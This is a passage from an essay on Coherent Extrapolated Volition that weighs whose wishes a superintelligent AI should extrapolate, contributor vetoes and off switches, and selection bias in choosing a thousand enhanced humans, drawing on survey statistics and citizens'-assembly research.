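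The solution is to start with conditions that don't mention wisdom. The AI works out how people would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster. It then asks how the people who are wiser by that definition would define it, and repeats the process, tracking how far it has moved from anyone who actually exists. A group of sages could gain extra weight this way only if a majority of the extrapolated people agreed on how to recognise them. Yudkowsky strongly dislikes even that, because it resembles disenfranchisement. He also warns against relying on whoever considers themselves wise, and against letting the programmers write their own definition of wisdom into the AI's search for leaders. He calls the latter "taking over the world by proxy".

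He finishes by arguing that if the best people alive are not good enough, the AI will have to extrapolate them further, and he asks why it should not extrapolate everyone.

### Testing the reply on people who really are enhanced

The thousand seem to avoid the circularity, because outsiders can check, without a theory of wisdom, that they reason better. To that extent the reply fails, since this kind of improvement doesn't depend on whose wishes the AI starts from. But that is no reason to start from fewer people's wishes. If the thousand discover that people who delete their jealousy also lose interest in their marriages, the AI can add that fact to its model of every living person and work out what each would then think of deleting jealousy.

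The reply still works for questions about what is worth wanting. Anyone who calls the thousand better judges of permanent loyalty is applying a standard, and that standard has to be somebody's. If it is the thousand's own, they are certifying themselves. If it is the project's, the project is choosing the world's values by choosing whom to admit. If it is everyone's, the AI is already starting from everyone's wishes, and the thousand are delegates selected on the basis of humanity's extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky's argument allows them extra weight only in that last case.

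His closing question is harder to defend, because it assumes that extrapolation works about as well for everyone. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, an essay posted online, argues for a small base from the opposite assumption. It proposes living Nobel laureates, perhaps without the Peace Prize winners. Scanning 7 billion brains might be impossible even when the AI is ready, and many people would refuse. A small, fairly similar group would have fewer conflicting wishes, so the AI would be more likely to get a usable answer. Most importantly, starting from refined values would reduce the harm from poor extrapolation. A superb extrapolation might bring a laureate and an uneducated villager to the same conclusions, but a mediocre one would leave both near where they began.

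The insurance argument is good, but it has less force for laureates than the essay suggests. As a reader pointed out in the comments, laureates stand out mainly for being clever, and CEV is already based on what everybody would think if they were cleverer. The same limitation applies to the thousand, because their procedure improved only their reasoning. If the extrapolation went badly, the AI would be left with roughly the wishes they have now, including the liking for altered minds that led them to volunteer. Yudkowsky describes extrapolation as climbing a mountain from the foothills of one's current self. Enhanced people have a head start, but each of them still starts from their own wishes.

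### The case for including everyone

Part of Yudkowsky's case is his rule that programmers get no extra vote, and he is equally unwilling to favour outsiders. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky says anyone may advise the builders, but he will delete the adviser's name from the advice before reading it. Without his name, "Give the world to Dennis" no longer helps Dennis, so he has to recommend a general policy.

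"Follow the enhanced" would pass this test because it contains no names. But once the thousand people have been enhanced, the description identifies them as precisely as a list of names would. For the test to be fair, people would have to give their advice before anyone knew who would be enhanced.

Yudkowsky also wants to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI. He asks what he would tell al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence, were competent enough to succeed and sincerely feared getting it wrong. They wouldn't listen if he told them to extrapolate only atheists' wishes, and he wouldn't listen if they told him to extrapolate only Muslims' wishes. Both sides could accept the advice to include the whole world, so he follows it himself. Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron and won't let each other program a number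 into an AI, but can both accept an AI that works the number out from the evidence.

The essay in favour of laureates answers that its author would prefer al-Qaeda programmers to start their AI from the wishes of all humanity, and still judges laureates to be a better starting point. That judgment could be correct, but the al-Qaeda programmers could say the same about their own scholars, and then both sides would have a reason to finish their AI first. The symmetrical rule, under which both sides start from all of humanity, is useful because it doesn't require anyone to agree about who is wise.

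Arbital adds that "the people who are still alive" is an easy line to agree on. It calls this a Schelling point, meaning a choice people would converge on without discussion because each expects the others to choose it. Stopping there is hard to justify. One could argue for leaving out other mammals because their extrapolated wishes might be horrifying, and because humanity's extrapolated wishes will provide for them anyway if humans ought to care about them. But the contributors could use the same two arguments to leave out the rest of humanity.

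Arbital starts from the wishes of all living people for a political reason, which is that people outside the project can support it, tolerate it or turn against it. It leaves out animals, which can't do any of these things, and the dead, who can't protest and whom the living can choose to include later. Small children and uncontacted tribes have no more power than the dead, but Arbital includes them because they will live in the resulting future, their relatives might object if they were left out, and an exception would complicate the rule.

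### Whether equal weight is the natural choice

If the base is meant to keep the peace, equal weight may be the wrong choice. A commenter on the Arbital page, apparently the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, lists competing proposals. One person wants equal weight for everyone alive, and another for every creature an AI could plausibly extrapolate. A rich woman wants weight to follow current influence, a traditionalist wants to count everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children wants to count future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these is a strong enough Schelling point to settle the dispute.

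The comment also argues that the obvious way to prevent conflict is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weight does nearly the reverse, because it takes a great deal of influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, the people best placed to obstruct the project. A well-meaning new dictator of the world could redistribute all resources equally or leave them where they were, and people would justifiably complain either way.

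This might matter less if a superintelligent AI makes everyone rich, because people who want only a happy, normal life could all have one. The commenter accepts that, but points out that many people also care about what happens in the wider world, and such wishes compete for the same resources. The wish for a ban on lasting changes to the mind is an example, because people who want the ban and people who oppose it can't both get their way, however rich the world becomes.

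The objection shows that equal weight is a choice that needs defending. It is less persuasive as a guide to what to do instead, because giving people weight according to their power to obstruct rewards them for becoming dangerous. Under equal weight, the thousand would have one eight-millionth of the total. If they also ran the project, the commenter's reasoning would give them far more because they could wreck it, not because they were wise. A designer might have to make that concession, and should then say that it was made to secure their cooperation.

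The thousand can still influence the outcome despite their small share. Yudkowsky says that under CEV, a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%. CEV also asks what people would want if they had "grown up farther together", so the AI has to model people influencing one another. Any good arguments the thousand have can then spread through the extrapolated population.

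Giving people equal weight requires a way of counting them, and enhancement could distort the count. In the story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, the villain Dr. Evil learns that a rival project is a week from launching CEV. He uploads himself, makes a trillion copies and gives each a slightly different experience so that they count as individuals. The rest of humanity ends up with less than 1% of the weight. A volunteer enhanced by brain emulation could do the same on a smaller scale, and 8 billion copies would give her about half the total. She might do so unintentionally, if she copied herself only to get more work done.

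One remedy is to fix the base at an earlier date. A commenter on the story asks why the population of 2000 would be fairer than that of 1900, since some groups grew faster than others in between. That objection is reasonable for any date, but a designer only needs a date before anyone could multiply to gain influence. Each person alive on the day before the first enhancement could have one share, and any later copies of that person would have to divide it. Children born afterwards would also need shares, and the extrapolated population could decide how to add them.

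### If most people's extrapolated wishes are cruel

Including everyone looks much less attractive if most people turn out to be cruel even under better conditions. In 2004 Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20% of people care about niceness when extrapolated. The other 80% wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might let anyone with a computer do anything with it, including creating and torturing innocent beings. They might also vote to remove the 20% from the group whose wishes the AI starts from. He called this "a real possibility".

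In Arbital's version, 90% of extrapolated humanity endorses a world in which they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. The example stipulates that the extrapolation works properly, so the result isn't due to a bug. Fairness to the 90% no longer settles the matter, because the artificial people are also owed fairness. The contributors wouldn't betray their supporters by rejecting this result, since the 90% never supported the project. Nor can they defer to the result as wiser than they are, because by their own standards it isn't. The 10% object strongly, but not strongly enough to outweigh the majority's enjoyment of its power.

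The natural response is to write some rights into the AI that no majority can remove. In the fourth question, a reader, Christian Rovner, presses Yudkowsky on this because he worries that CEV could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky answers that an AI can learn of an inalienable right only from people who believe in it, so writing one in imposes one's own view on everybody. He adds that if he wrote down ten such rights, at least three would be wrong. He guesses that whatever system humanity chose to replace CEV would include a bill of rights, but he wants humanity to write it.

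He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that the AI should extrapolate each person separately and give them what they want. A collective process can later decide to leave individuals alone, but a process that starts with separate individuals can't later become collective, because it has no shared procedure for changing the rules between them. Any mistake the programmers made in those rules would therefore be permanent.

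### The contributors' check

Arbital's guard against the cruel majority is the veto described earlier, in which the AI predicts whether the contributors would approve. The procedure has three stages.

1. **Everyone.** The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone alive, as though nobody were going to check the result. If an extrapolated person would worry about the check, the AI removes that worry, so that people don't shape their answer to get it through.
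2. **The first vote.** The AI extrapolates the contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and has them accept or reject the result as a whole. The AI also removes any thought that they might do better out of the fallback, which leaves them to judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. If they accept it, the AI carries it out.
3. **The fallback and the second vote.** If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's wishes and welfare. The contributors vote on this second result in the same way. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely and the project thinks again.

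In the example, the contributors would reject a world of enslaved artificial people. The fallback would keep all 8 billion people in the base and drop only the parts of them that would act without regard for others. Arbital presents this filter as poetic justice, since someone who thinks it is fine to disregard others can hardly complain when the project disregards that part of them. Arbital also argues that if the contributors reject both results, fairness doesn't oblige them to run a machine they would regret having built.

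The check works only if the contributors are kinder than the majority. The example assumes they are, but nothing in the procedure ensures it. If the contributors were the cruel ones, they could block a decent result twice, though they couldn't replace it with their own. Weighting by contribution also favours whoever paid for the project.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, enhanced researchers would do much of the technical work, so they would be among the main contributors and hold much of this veto. The veto is a smaller power than directing the AI, and easier to justify, because contributors can use it only to force the fallback or a shutdown. But it goes beyond stopping provable mistakes. The researchers would be judging whether an outcome is horrible, and improved reasoning alone doesn't qualify them to do that.

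### The Last Judge, and off switches without steering wheels

A simpler safeguard is a single living person who can only approve the outcome or stop it. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky called this person the Last Judge and said they should be chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. He was unsure whether a well-designed AI would need one.

The judge has to distinguish a terrible future from an unfamiliar one, as the ancient Greeks would with their CEV machine. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether ending slavery had been a good idea if it led there. He is certain that something about even a very good future would horrify people today. An enhanced judge might be better at seeing past the strangeness. But someone who has altered her own mind might also see nothing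 wrong with a future in which everyone has to alter theirs, which most people would want the judge to stop.

The Last Judge follows from a more general rule: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Until the AI is irrevocably running, the programmers may refuse to go on, vote to dissolve it or leave that decision to a judge, but they may not adjust a running CEV to get an outcome they prefer. Yudkowsky reasons that anyone may decline to take part in something, whereas adjusting the result amounts to taking over the world. He says humanity is no worse off after a "no" than it was before.

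That last claim holds only if nobody else is about to launch a worse AI. If a reckless rival is a month behind, switching the AI off may decide the future as much as steering it would. Programmers who can use the off switch as often as they like could also steer the outcome, by rejecting each result and changing the procedure slightly until they got the future they wanted. Yudkowsky therefore limits how many times they may try.

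### Three attempts and 1.6 bits

If the programmers reject the result of extrapolating everyone's wishes, Yudkowsky would let them try a different base. The AI might extrapolate an idealised generic human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of genetically diverse people who are all unusually kind. An imaginary population has an advantage over a real group of kind people because it has no property to protect and no friends to reward. But someone has to define kindness to imagine such a population, and Yudkowsky had warned against programmers writing their own definitions of wisdom and kindness. He limits the damage, without removing the difficulty, by suggesting that the programmers get about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future.

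A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, when both answers are equally likely. Two such answers can pick out one of four options, three can pick out one of eight, and in general *b* bits pick out one of 2^*b*. To find the number of bits in a choice among *N* options, one reverses this and takes the logarithm to base 2. For three options:

log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585, because 2^1.585 ≈ 3

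This comes to about 1.6 bits, more than one yes-or-no answer and less than two. Yudkowsky warns against searching through sixteen solutions for a good one, which would take 4 bits. He thinks that if the first attempt fails, the programmers should rethink their whole strategy before trying again.

The figure of 1.6 bits is the maximum for a choice among three results. If the programmers can also reject all three and give up, there are four possible endings and the maximum is 2 bits. If they stop at the first tolerable result, their influence is usually smaller. For example, if there is a 90% chance that they accept the first result, a 9% chance that they accept the second and a 1% chance that they accept the third, the average is about half a bit. The contributors' check also has three possible endings (the result for everyone, the fallback or a shutdown), so it too allows at most 1.6 bits.

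A single bit could separate a good future from extinction, because bits measure how finely someone can choose, not how much depends on the choice. The limit does prevent detailed control, since nobody can specify a whole moral code with three attempts.

The power to choose the base can be measured in the same way. Specifying one particular group of 1,000 people out of 8 billion takes about 24,000 bits. Most of those groups would probably lead the AI to similar rules, so much of this choice would have little effect. Even so, a designer who hand-picked a base of 1,000 people could shape the result far more than one who had three attempts at extrapolating everybody, and could do so before any Last Judge had anything to review.

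## Choosing who is enhanced: volunteers, experts, early adopters or a random sample

Even if the AI starts from everyone's wishes, somebody has to choose which thousand people are enhanced, and that choice may determine much of what they later recommend. If nine in ten of them already like the idea of altering minds, their advice will probably favor it, however well they reason afterward. This kind of difference between the group and the population is called a selection effect, because it existed before anyone was enhanced.

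How much a selection effect matters depends on the group's job. A project can choose people for technical work on ability alone, as it would choose any engineers. A group of advisers mainly needs to include someone who can make each serious argument. But if the thousand can veto or direct, the AI is treating what they want after enhancement as a guide to what everybody would want after enhancement, so a skewed group is a serious problem. The skew would be harmless if enhancement led people to the same conclusions wherever they started, but nobody knows whether it would.

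### Matching traits and matching opinions

Representativeness is how closely a group matches the population it stands for. A group can match the population in traits such as age, sex and country and still differ greatly from it in opinion. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to deliberate on a public question, usually set quotas for traits and hope that this will make the group's opinions representative too.

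In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew panels of 40 from a pool of 1,151 people in the UK and checked how well each panel matched the pool's level of concern about climate change. With purely random draws, about 9.4% of the seats would have had to go to people with a different level of concern to make the match exact. The figure was 9.5% with quotas for seven demographic traits and 9.1% when quotas for political party were added, even though party and climate concern were moderately correlated. A direct quota for climate concern cut it to 3.5%.

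The same researchers asked people to choose which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. Sharing a party or a level of climate concern mattered more than sharing any demographic trait. Demographic traits still mattered, particularly to the youngest respondents, who were noticeably less willing to be represented by someone of a different age.

A designer could therefore set a quota for opinions about lasting changes to the mind. This works for questions the designer has thought of. But the thousand may later face questions nobody has asked yet, such as what an uploaded person owes to her copies, and a quota can't balance opinions that people haven't formed. Genuinely random selection gives some protection because it doesn't favour any opinion, including the ones nobody thought to measure.

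### An open call for volunteers

The decisive advantage of volunteers is that they agreed to be enhanced. No decent project would operate on people's brains against their will, so every enhanced group will consist of volunteers in that sense. An open call is also cheap, and people who come forward on their own are less likely to drop out. But willingness to join is tied to the opinions the AI is meant to learn about.

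The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the resulting error. Give each person in the population a 1 if they join the group and a 0 if they don't. Give them another 1 if they favour allowing lasting changes to the mind and a 0 if they oppose it. Then

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

Here the error is the group's average opinion minus the population's, *N* is the size of the population, and *n* is the size of the group. The standard deviation *σ* measures how much opinion varies, and *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between joining the group and holding the opinion.

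The formula follows from algebra and holds however people came to join. The group's average minus the population's average equals the covariance between joining and opinion, divided by the fraction of people who join, *f* = *n*/*N*. That covariance is the correlation between joining and opinion multiplied by the standard deviation of each. The standard deviation of joining is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and dividing it by *f* gives the middle term, √((1 − *f*)/*f*).

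Suppose that 40% of humanity favours allowing lasting changes, and that the correlation between favouring them and volunteering is only 0.00011. With 1,000 volunteers out of 8 billion people:

- √((8,000,000,000 − 1,000)/1,000) ≈ 2,828
- *σ* = √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.490
- error ≈ 0.00011 × 2,828 × 0.490 ≈ 0.152

About 55% of the volunteers favour lasting changes, roughly 15 percentage points more than in humanity as a whole. A proposal that most of humanity opposes therefore has a majority among the thousand before anybody has been enhanced.

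When so few people join, the correlation can't be large. Meng's formula puts its upper limit in this case at about 0.00043, which it would reach only if all thousand volunteers were supporters. The example's correlation of 0.00011 means that supporters are about 1.85 times as likely to volunteer as opponents, which is a modest guess for a procedure that itself makes lasting changes to the mind.

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, meaning the size of a simple random sample whose expected squared error would be as large. For a small group, this is roughly 1 divided by (*N* − *n*)/*n* × *ρ*²:

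1/(2,828² × 0.00011²) ≈ 10

The thousand volunteers are about as accurate a guide to what humanity thinks as ten people picked at random. They are worse in one respect, because each new group of volunteers would err in favour of altered minds, while ten random people could err in either direction.

A bigger group doesn't help either. If the project recruited 100,000 people and supporters were still 1.85 times as likely to come forward, 55% of the recruits would still be in favour. A pollster who treated them as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.3 points, even though the figure was 15 points too high. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

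The formula assumes that people report their opinions truthfully, but candidates who want a place might hide their doubts. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to researchers who had applied the formula to vaccination surveys, objects that it leaves out every source of error except selection and that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. Meng also stresses that the correlation applies to only one question at a time, so the same thousand people could be a badly skewed sample on altering minds and a nearly perfect one on fishing rights.

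### Why weighting doesn't repair the sample

Pollsters usually deal with a skewed sample by weighting it. If young people are over-represented, each young person's answer counts for less. This corrects for the number of young people in the sample, but not for any differences between the young people who joined and those who didn't.

Suppose half of humanity is young and half is old, and 50% of the young and 30% of the old favour lasting changes. Overall support is 40%, as before. In both age groups, supporters are 1.85 times as likely as opponents to volunteer, so 65% of the young volunteers and 44% of the old ones are in favour. If three-quarters of the volunteers are young, 60% of all volunteers are in favour. Weighting the two age groups equally reduces this to 55%. That is still 15 points too high, because supporters are more likely to volunteer than opponents of the same age, and weighting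 by age can't correct for that. Weighting by country, sex and education as well would help only as far as those traits explain why some people want to join and others don't.

To remove the error entirely, the project would have to weight each volunteer by the inverse of their chance of joining. That chance depends on the opinion in question and on much else that nobody has recorded. Meng also shows, in a second version of the formula, that unequal weights make the middle term larger, so they reduce the error only if they lower the correlation enough to compensate.

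Selection bias can persist even when a sample is chosen to resemble the population. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied Meng's formula to a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The survey's organisers had matched respondents to US adults on traits such as sex and race, but the sample still underestimated Donald Trump's vote. Its 4,222 respondents in Texas were about as informative as 19 randomly chosen voters, and its 4,035 in California about as informative as 13. Part of the gap arose because some respondents never voted, but a bias remained when Chooi looked only at confirmed voters. Weights that included how people had actually voted removed most of the bias, but that information is available only after the election.

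Chooi found that correcting the 2024 figures with the correlations measured in 2016 cut the typical error in Trump's share from 13 points to 5. The thousand have no earlier election to provide such correlations, and Meng points out that a sample can't reveal its own correlation, since everyone in it joined. The project would need an outside benchmark, such as a separate random survey that puts the same questions to the public before the procedure begins. Some people would refuse the survey too, but far fewer than would refuse brain surgery.

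### Experts

Instead of making an open call, a program could enhance people who already know a great deal. Selectors can check their past work, and making a good researcher better may bring more benefit than making an average person good at research. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan needs such people. But experts choose their field, often because they like it, and then have a career in it to protect.

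AI experts, for example, are more optimistic about AI than the American public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts, both surveyed in 2024. According to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 17% of the public. eWeek reports that 47% of experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life and 15% were more concerned than excited, compared with 11% and 51% of the public.

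The experts may be right, in which case the public would move towards their view as it learned more, and an AI that extrapolated everyone's wishes could discover this without giving the experts special standing. Or perhaps people who expect good things from AI go to work on it, and the 39-point gap largely existed before they became experts. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations. The gap also depends on the question, since McClain and colleagues found that both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried about too little regulation.

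It isn't even clear who the experts are on the thousand's question. Neuroscientists know what a treatment does to the brain, and psychiatrists know how patients feel afterwards, but neither profession has special knowledge of whether a person should be able to make a loyalty permanent. A monk who took lifelong vows, or a woman who left a cult, may know more about that.

#### Enhancing the researchers first

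The most detailed proposal for enhancing experts first comes from a debate over whether cognitive enhancement should wait for moral enhancement. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people cleverer is dangerous unless they also become morally better, because a corrupt few could use their new abilities to build weapons of mass destruction. John Harris replied that more people would die if we waited, since cleverer scientists could cure diseases sooner. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that waiting would also delay moral enhancement, because developing it requires scientific progress that cleverer researchers could provide.

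They propose two stages. In the first, only researchers working on moral enhancement may have cognitive enhancement, under regulation. The second begins if that research produces a safe and effective moral enhancement. Anyone who wants moral enhancement can then have it, and those who have already accepted it can also have cognitive enhancement.

Gordon and Ragonese answer the objection that some of the researchers will be corrupt by arguing that a small, carefully chosen group is very unlikely to contain anyone who wants to destroy humanity, and that psychological screening would lower the risk further. They admit that the technology could leak to the public during the first stage, but judge this risk smaller than the risk of never developing moral enhancement.

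These answers are reasonable for a research programme but don't go far enough for a group that an AI would follow. The screening is designed to exclude people with catastrophic intentions and pass those who are merely flawed, but flawed people could still be poor choices to direct the world. Their reply on inequality is weaker. They say the first stage is less open to worries about an enhanced elite because it restricts enhancement to a minority, but that restriction is how such an elite would form.

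The two-stage plan would also let the first group shape every later one. People who spend their careers on moral enhancement presumably believe that altering the brain can make someone a better person, so they would start on one side of the thousand's question. They would then decide what counts as moral improvement, and everyone who wanted greater intelligence would have to take their treatment. If an AI later consulted the enhanced, they would agree with one another partly because they had all taken the same treatment.

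### Early adopters

A designer might prefer to choose nobody and have the AI defer to whoever has already enhanced themselves. If the enhancement is AI assistance, this may happen anyway, because the heaviest users will be ahead before any project begins. Early adopters take the risks themselves, and they know from experience how the technology affects a person. Since no official picks them, nobody can be accused of filling the group with allies.

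But who is enhanced depends instead on price and taste. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) review earlier research in which men, younger people and people with more education tended to view AI more favourably and trust it more. Attitude isn't the same as use, but people who distrust AI probably aren't the ones who spend all day reasoning with it. Companies already have a version of this problem. They train models on human feedback that often comes from crowdworkers, technology workers and students, so the preferences of a narrow group shape products for everybody.

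Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries said they wanted from an AI. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%, while most other values were mentioned by fewer than a quarter of respondents. But people meant different things by truthfulness, with some wanting sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. The respondents were all English-speaking crowdworkers, so they were probably more alike than humanity is. An AI that took its idea of good reasoning from its keenest users would be settling disagreements that most people had no say in.

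Embryo screening selects more sharply by wealth, because one IVF cycle and scores for five embryos cost about $27,500 at the prices D'Agostino reports. The scores probably also work best for families of Western European descent, given where the genetic data come from. Any enhanced people would have been raised by parents who chose to be early adopters.

If an AI deferred to early adopters, the incentives would get worse, because anyone who wanted influence over the world would have a reason to buy enhancement. A rich family or a government could buy it for hundreds of loyal people. A designer who lets the AI learn from early adopters should at least choose the members of any group with real power in some other way.

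### Drawing lots

Random selection is the only one of the four methods that aims to break the link between people's opinions and whether they join. In a true random sample of 1,000 people, the typical error on the thousand's question would be about 1.5 percentage points, a tenth of the volunteers' error. A public draw is also hard to rig. But no country can compel people to be enhanced, so the version a project could run is a civic lottery, the method organisers use for citizens' assemblies.

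In a civic lottery, organisers first invite thousands of people at random, then draw the panel from those who accept, using quotas to correct for some groups accepting at higher rates than others. The Living Library's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* describes how Climate Assembly UK sent out 30,000 letters, a fifth of them to the poorest postcodes, to fill 110 places.

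The quotas create a difficulty of their own. If few people without a degree accept, each of them needs a much higher chance of selection than a graduate, so the chances can't all be equal. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, made them as equal as the quotas allow. Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, doesn't fill seats one at a time, as earlier methods did. It works with whole panels that meet every quota and looks for the fairest lottery among them:

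1. It starts with a few valid panels and finds the probabilities for drawing each one that make the least likely person's chance as high as possible.
2. It searches for another valid panel that would improve the result, adds it and recalculates.
3. When no further panel helps, it goes on to raise the second-lowest chance, then the third-lowest, and so on.
4. It draws one panel at random, using the final probabilities.

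In one assembly, 1,727 people were competing for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%. An older algorithm gave some of them a chance of 0.03% or less, which in practice shut them out. Under the LEXIMIN algorithm, nobody's chance was below 2.6%. A newer proposal, *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), spreads the probability as evenly as possible over all panels that satisfy the quotas, so the organisers have no discretion once the quotas are fixed. That would matter a lot for a group with influence over an AI, because people would look for signs of rigging.

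#### Who accepts the invitation

Neither algorithm can select people who never entered the pool, and they are nearly everybody. *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (2017) lists acceptance rates collected by the political scientist Vincent Jacquet, including 1% for America Speaks, 3% in Belgium and 5.7% in Ontario. At 3%, a project with a thousand places would have to invite about 333,000 people to get a pool of 10,000.

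People willing to join an assembly can hold different opinions from the rest of the population, even when they are invited at random. The heiress Marlene Engelhorn set up the Good Council in Austria in 2024 to decide how to give away €25 million of her money. Organisers invited 10,000 residents at random, and *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) reports that 1,422 registered, a very good response. Members received €1,200 a weekend, with childcare and interpreters if they needed them. Organisers used the LEXIMIN algorithm to select 50 people who closely matched the population across 35 categories. Yet *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) found that people willing to take part were more politically engaged than other Austrians and more in favour of redistribution.

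Taking part made the members better informed. They were 31 percentage points more likely than unselected volunteers to know how much wealth the richest 1% own. Their support for wealth and inheritance taxes did not change, though it was already too high to rise much. Six weekends of expert evidence are at most a mild enhancement, but the result is a reason not to assume that a lopsided group will correct itself as it learns.

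Some of the differences would be hard to anticipate when setting quotas. In another Austrian experiment, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), *Representative Personalities?*, found that people who accepted a standard invitation differed from the population in locus of control, the extent to which people believe they control what happens in their lives. This belief could easily affect whether someone wants the freedom to rebuild their own character, but few organisers would think to measure it.

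#### A lottery for the whole world

There is no list of everyone in the world, so the Global Assembly, which set out to recruit a worldwide citizens' panel on climate change, first drew places instead of people. Democracy Without Borders reports that an algorithm picked points on the map in September 2025, weighted by population and tilted slightly towards regions vulnerable to climate change. Local organisations were to find candidates near each point, and a second lottery would choose the 105 members. Global Assembly's *How we will select the participants* explains that each local organisation recruits four to six people by knocking on doors and stopping passers-by, and that the second lottery balances attitudes to climate change as well as gender, age, education and geography.

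This is close to what the thousand would need, including the quota for opinion. Its weak point is the local host, who decides which doors to knock on. Hosts have little to gain by cheating when they recruit for a climate panel, but they might gain a great deal if the recruits were to advise a world-shaping AI, so outsiders would need to watch the recruitment at every site.

A lottery isn't the best method for every role. *How to constitute global citizens' forums* uses a proposed global assembly on genome editing to compare random selection with choosing people who together represent every main line of argument, or choosing those whom the decision affects most. If the thousand only advise, covering the arguments may matter more than matching the population's proportions. A random thousand would usually miss a view held by one person in 5,000, and that view might be the one the AI most needs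 to hear.

### Selecting for good character

A random sample of humanity will include some cruel people, and enhancement might make them better at being cruel. *Why would making humans smarter help?* therefore calls for people who start out "visibly altruistic and charitable". The blog post *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests looking for a long career spent helping others, a talent for introspection, good reports from close friends and relatives, and physical signs of empathy. It also recommends enhancing a cohort, because one person enhanced alone might develop in a strange direction.

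A commenter on the post would also select for honesty and a history of keeping promises, especially promises that required sacrifice and that the person expected no reward for keeping. The commenter argues that general kindness might not protect the people who exist now, because a much more capable mind could come to care about all the happier beings it might create in their place. A commitment to particular people is harder to reinterpret.

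A record of promises that required sacrifice is also hard to fake after the fact. Charity that begins in the week the project is announced proves very little. But whoever judges the evidence will be influenced by their own opinions. For example, judges would disagree about whether a missionary had spent a lifetime serving people or meddling in their lives. The post's author admits to having no principled way to select people and can name only one good starting point, Eliezer Yudkowsky. That choice may be sincere, but few people outside the author's circle would have made it.

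A stricter test gives the judges more power. If 40% of all candidates favour lasting changes and a screen excludes the worst 5% of candidates, support among the rest will stay between about 37% and 42%, even if the screen removes only supporters or only opponents. A search for the best 1% could select a group that unanimously held either view. A designer should therefore use character only to rule people out, on published grounds such as a history of violence or fraud, and choose among the rest by lottery. The judges could also be chosen by lot, so that the project's own staff don't decide whether their friends qualify.

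Choosing a thousand decent people rather than a thousand exceptionally good ones has a real drawback, which may be serious if the group will direct the AI. But it is hard to see why 8 billion people should trust a project's opinion about who is exceptionally good.

### People who would take a seat but refuse enhancement

Even a perfect lottery can produce a skewed group if the people drawn can refuse enhancement. Suppose the project draws 1,000 people at random, all of them agree to serve, and 400 of them favour allowing lasting changes to the mind. The project then explains the procedure, and 60% of the supporters and 20% of the opponents accept it. The enhanced group has 240 supporters and 120 opponents, so support rises from 40% to 67%, a larger skew than the open call produced. These acceptance rates are invented, but the direction is easy to guess, because people who think nobody should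 permanently alter their mind will be reluctant to alter their own.

When someone drops out of an assembly, the organizers usually replace them with someone of similar age, sex and background. Here, that would fill the 640 empty places with more people who are willing to be enhanced, and support would stay at about 67%.

A quota for opinion would better match how many people object to enhancement, but it would exclude one of the main reasons they object. The project could keep inviting people until it had 400 supporters and 600 opponents who would all accept the procedure. But opponents who would accept it are unusual. One might want a ban because he expects employers to pressure their staff into treatment. A woman who believes that remaking the mind is a desecration would give the same answer to the survey, but she would refuse the procedure and so never be included.

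The only way to keep her is to let her serve without being enhanced. She might be unable to follow some of what the others work out, and they might find her slow. But she could still tell them and the AI when a rule that seemed harmless to people who had all permanently altered their minds would be intolerable to someone who hadn't. The AI can also learn from her, but not from the enhanced members, what a person like her thinks after hearing the same evidence without being enhanced. A project that excludes her should not describe its thousand members as a sample of humanity, however carefully it drew the original names.

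## What the unenhanced can consent to

The thousand volunteers won't be a representative sample of humanity, but they might still speak for it if humanity authorized them, that is, gave them the standing to decide or speak on its behalf. Authorization can matter more than resemblance: for example, voters often elect lawyers who are nothing like them, and those elections are still valid.

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) separates authorization from accountability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains, authorization is how a representative gets her position, and accountability is the power of the people she represents to punish her or make her respond to them. Neither guarantees that she represents them well. Pitkin thought that representing people means acting in their interest and being responsive to them, so a vote could put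 the thousand in office and still leave humanity badly represented.

### Delegates and trustees

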